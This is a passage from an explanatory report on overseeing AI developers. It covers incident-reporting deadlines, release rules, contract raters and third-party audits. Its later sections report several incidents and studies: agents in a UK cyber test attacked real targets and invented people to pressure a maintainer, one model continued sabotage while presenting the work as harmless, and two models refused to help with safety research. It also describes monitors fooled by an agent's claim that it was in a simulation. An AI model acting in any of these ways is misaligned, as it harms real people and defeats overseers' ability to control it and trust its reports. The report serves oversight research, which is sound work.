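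The European code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
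| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company has done about it. The company adds an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Its final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must analyze the cause.

These deadlines give regulators a chance to notice that several companies have the same problem. But the deadline may never start for a company that doesn't look for incidents. Reporting an incident also doesn't take the model out of use, so the developer needs its own rule for withdrawing it, such as switching back to the previous version within a day of a confirmed death.

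### Rules for stopping a release

Managers find it easier to accept a bad result if they agreed on the limit before they saw it. Companies that sign the European code define measurable levels of risk in advance, add a safety margin and release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI has similar thresholds for severe risks. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity or self-improvement abilities.

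In the fever medicine example, the release rule might require that specialists find no dangerous dose in 3,000 replies about children's medicine. By the rule of three, passing this test would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. The release rule also has to cover repeated attempts. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes only a cosmetic change and draws a new sample each time, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 23%. The developer should therefore require evidence that a repair addressed the fault, and a larger sample after each failed test.

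Thresholds apply only to what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy, so the experts' unease did not trigger anything. A second rule should cover such warnings by requiring a named person to state in writing, before the release, what the team did to investigate each one and why the release can go ahead. This takes perhaps an hour per warning and makes it harder to ignore one just because it is inconvenient or badly worded.

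Some testers should also be able to delay a release themselves. A company could let any two experienced testers hold a release for five working days, after which an executive who isn't responsible for the product decides whether to release it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had delayed every one, the total delay would have been five weeks.

### Warnings from contractors and secrecy agreements

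The experts who had doubts about GPT-4o worked inside OpenAI, and the company still launched the update. Contract raters are much further from the decision. When Google commented on the dismissal of the Bard raters, for example, it addressed their employment but not the warning one of them had sent to Congress.

Raters may also not know whom to tell. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. If employees find this hard to follow, a contractor who sees one task at a time is unlikely to understand it.

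Secrecy agreements add to the problem. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under one, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR wrote that it had changed none of its conclusions and understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public facts, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An individual rater, who can lose her job, has more reason to stay silent than a well-known organisation does.

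The European code lists protection from retaliation as one sign of a healthy company. The protection covers people who learn of a systemic risk through work for the developer and report it to the authorities on reasonable grounds. This should include contractors. The experts who led the drafting still saw gaps in the law and recommended a dedicated channel for reports about AI. Without waiting for one, developers can state in every rater's contract that the duty of secrecy does not apply to reports of serious danger, and name the safety team and the public authority that will receive them.

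## Audits and outside evaluators

The developer controls most of the checks described so far, from writing the rubric to deciding whether the model is ready. Outsiders can check this work in three ways. In the fever medicine example, they could:

- test the model, by asking the chatbot hundreds of questions about children's medicine and having doctors check the doses
- inspect the process, by finding out whether the developer's raters would notice a wrong dose and what happens when one of them reports it
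- verify a claim, for example by looking up the records if the developer says that specialists found no dangerous dose in 3,000 replies.

A model can do well in the test even if the rating process is poor, because the test may happen not to produce the rare wrong dose that the raters would miss. The claim about 3,000 replies can be true but mean little if the developer left out questions about babies.

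*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for combining all three. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of leading AI companies. The paper defines such an audit as checking a company's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Most outside assessments today use only public information and products.

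### Auditing a rating operation

Nobody seems to have published a full audit of contractor ratings, but the method is simple. Suppose a developer's raters scored a million replies to medical questions in three months. They flagged 20,000 and passed the other 980,000, meaning they gave those replies acceptable scores and did not escalate them.

The auditor should draw the sample herself from the complete log. If the developer draws it, or first removes tasks it considers faulty, the sample may leave out the worst cases. She could, for example, pick 2,000 passed replies and 500 flagged ones at random. The passed replies need most of the attention because they include every reply that raters should have flagged but didn't.

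Two doctors then independently label each reply. They see the whole conversation and have 15 minutes to look things up, but they don't see the rater's score or whether the rater flagged the reply. A third doctor settles disagreements. The two doctors need 1,250 hours in total, which would cost about $131,000 at $105 an hour. The raters spent 50,000 hours on the original million replies, at three minutes each.

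| | Passed by raters | Flagged by raters |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 980,000 | 20,000 |
| Replies the doctors relabel | 2,000 | 500 |
| Harmful, according to the doctors | 10 | 200 |
| Estimated harmful replies in the whole group | 4,900 | 8,000 |

The estimated miss rate is 4,900 / (4,900 + 8,000), or 38%. An auditor who forgot to scale up the two samples would divide 10 by 210 and report a miss rate of 5%.

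The estimate is still rough because the doctors found only ten misses, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 23% to 53%. Some of those misses may also be the doctors' own mistakes. If they wrongly call one acceptable reply in 500 harmful, about four of the ten aren't real, so somebody should recheck them all, which takes only a few hours.

Next, the auditor has to find out why the raters missed these replies. She can check the rubric first by asking the doctors whether each reply could seriously hurt someone and whether it breaks the developer's rules. If a reply is dangerous but breaks no rule, the rubric is at fault, as Meta's instructions on romantic messages to children were.

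To test whether the time limit caused raters to miss wrong doses, an auditor can mix the replies containing those errors with acceptable ones and give them to other raters from the same workforce. Half of these raters get the usual three minutes and half get fifteen. If both groups miss the wrong doses, the raters probably lack knowledge or tools rather than time.

Finally, the auditor should trace what happened to replies that raters escalated. For a random sample of 50, she can ask when someone opened the report, what that person decided and what changed in the model, if anything. She should then give the current chatbot the prompts that produced those replies, because a closed report doesn't prove that anyone fixed the fault. She should also check whether raters had already raised the problems behind serious complaints.

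Auditors need records from the staffing firm as well as from the developer. Google, for example, said it left the Bard raters' performance reviews to the staffing firm Appen. Auditors should also talk to raters without anyone from either company present, since the logs don't show warnings that raters were afraid to send.

### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The best recent example of outside testing concerns AI agents rather than chatbot replies. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, ran a computer security challenge 122 times across seven models. In each run, the agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the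 models could do.

In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When the project's volunteer maintainer objected, the agent invented people to pressure the maintainer, who still refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it considers this the first time an AI agent has deceived people so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

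These figures give only a rough idea of how often such behaviour occurs, even under the same conditions. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%, and the rate for the other five models together could be as high as 7%. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules.

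Ordinary users don't get these models with the filters switched off, so the test shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in everyday use.

AISI also made mistakes. It had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for such behaviour, which began on July 25. Three days later, a general security system detected suspicious traffic, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It then scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident, which is sensible because an outside evaluator, like a developer, can miss problems in its own work.

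### Did the developers already know?

Anthropic had described milder reckless behaviour in the safety documents for earlier models, but it apparently did not know how severe the tendency could become. The company said publicly that it had never seen this form of dishonesty in an internal evaluation, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

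On July 30, five days before AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed that it had found three other security exercises in which its models broke into real systems. In a later assessment of those cases, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

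OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because agents in one of its own tests had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July. This doesn't prove the company had seen GPT-5.6 Sol behave as it did at AISI.

Anthropic's three cases also show why outsiders should examine the records behind a developer's account. In July the company called the cases closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After more thorough work, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

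The July search also missed a fourth case. Anthropic had used AI to help search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but it had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. It discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. METR hadn't yet investigated anything, so just having to hand over complete records helped expose the omission.

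### When two investigators disagree

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 attack on October 23. Both replayed parts of the original run, changing the model's notes to see what it would do. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than the share of original runs with unsanctioned actions because these replays began when the agent was already close to attacking.

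The two analyses differ on whether a warning helps. Infobae reports that in Anthropic's replays, clearly warning the model about harm to real people before the attack reduced the share of replays in which it went ahead from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 5% of replays, even when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI told the model its target was a real person and saw no fall in the attack rate.

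The contradiction may have arisen because the investigators changed different notes or started from different points. A developer that read only the more favourable analysis might think a better warning would solve the problem. Reading both gives it a reason to test the warning again before relying on it.

### What other outside tests have found

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with the research.

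A different AISI study looked at what models do when the record of a task already contains sabotage. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, often continued the sabotage in its private reasoning while presenting the work as harmless. This mismatch appeared in 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage after such reasoning, compared with 5% to 8% for two other models. AISI doesn't know the cause. A rater who read only the model's account of its work would probably have approved the work.

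Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which AISI calls an important limitation of this research. An advantage of auditing past ratings is that neither the chatbot nor the raters can adjust their behaviour for the auditor, because the replies and scores already exist.

Brundage and colleagues mention cases where AISI and its US counterpart found safety problems before a release and the developers then dealt with them.

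### What the rules require

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in requiring audits. SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already require such companies to publish safety plans, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that their laws don't require audits. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

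Two California bills concern the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI developers. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditor misconduct.

Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, companies should use independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests. A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified ones and found none.

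Other promises depend on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

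Since then, calls for outside control have grown. Kumari describes an October 13 open letter in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for independent oversight and a register of serious AI incidents. Meta, which had its own incident, now says it will require independent verification that its test environments are cut off from the internet. This would have prevented several of the summer's incidents, but it is unrelated to how well people judge replies.

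None of these rules appears to set a standard for human rating work, such as a maximum miss rate or a minimum time per reply. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, lists catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance among the subjects a developer's safety plan must cover. A wrong dose of fever medicine is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. An auditor might still examine the ratings if the safety plan relied on them to show, for example, that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. A developer that didn't mention ratings in its plan could probably keep them out of the audit.

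Morrison Foerster also notes that the law protects employees who raise safety concerns. Contract raters aren't usually the developer's employees, so they may not have this protection.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. The clearest evidence comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

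The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and later the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report an excessive reading as legal. The plants in this group also reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each one helped. Pollution is also easier to measure than harm in a chatbot's reply. But an audit of ratings could copy the whole arrangement. Developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the auditors, and another group of doctors would relabel a small share of each auditor's sample.

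Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want new ways of paying for audits, though their proposed private system would still include for-profit auditors.

A government body such as AISI avoids the problem of fees, but it still depends on companies for access. The Indian Express notes that it gets this access through voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked the results could narrow the next agreement.

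### How much an auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting confidential material by having only a few auditors see the most sensitive records, on the company's premises and under strict secrecy agreements. The board then gets the full report, and the company and auditor can publish a shorter one.

They also describe four assurance levels, which tell readers how much of an audit depends on trusting the company:

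| Level | What it means | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company | Yes |
| 2 | More access to non-public information and a broader look at the company | The authors' near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checking | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

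Ratings may be easier to check at a high level than models. A developer's spreadsheet of past ratings could be incomplete, but an auditor can compare it with the staffing firm's payment records, which ought to show every task that raters completed. The developer could then hide a batch of bad ratings only if the staffing firm changed its records as well.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is a good model for access after an incident. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

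Embedded evaluators could go further, because they would be present before anything went wrong. They might notice a bad rubric in the week somebody wrote it. But they might also become friendly with the staff they check, or depend on the company for their next job. The waiting periods would help with the dependence on the company, and changing the evaluators regularly would help with both problems.

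### Too few qualified people

Even AISI, which has far more experience than most evaluators, set up some of its tasks incorrectly. If every large developer needs a yearly audit from 2028, new firms will enter the market quickly, and some won't know enough to do audits well. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations, since few organisations have all the necessary skills.

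AI can do some of the reading in an audit, as it did in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it can also make the same mistake as the agent it is checking. When Anthropic tested new monitoring programs on its own incidents, the ones that read the agents' reasoning missed the attack by Mythos 5 because they accepted the agent's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. An auditor who uses an AI judge should therefore also run it on the agent's actions alone, without the reasoning.

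The shortage is less serious for rating work. Relabelling medical replies takes doctors, a statistician and someone who can read a database, none of whom needs to know how to train a language model. A developer could commission such an audit now.

### Reports that reassure without testing

An auditor can confirm that a company has a rubric, a training course and an escalation form without finding out whether raters catch anything. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become this kind of checkbox exercise. The Illinois law carries the same risk, since a company can fully comply with a weak protocol. According to the law firm Akerman, auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

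Financial auditing has long had this problem, despite detailed standards and a regulator. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, reported that in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Checking only that each auditor had filed a report would not have revealed these failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors.

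The simplest safeguard for audits of ratings is to require the auditor to publish a number. Readers are unlikely to feel falsely reassured by a report that raters missed 38% of harmful medical replies, with a range of 23% to 53%. The auditor should also publish how she drew the sample and how many replies the doctors disagreed about, so that another team can repeat the work.

The miss rate should also have an expiry date. A rate measured in March may be wrong by May if the developer has shortened the raters' deadline, replaced the staffing firm or released a chatbot whose errors are harder to see. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. A developer could relabel a few hundred passed replies every month to check for large changes in the miss rate, and commission a new audit after each major release.
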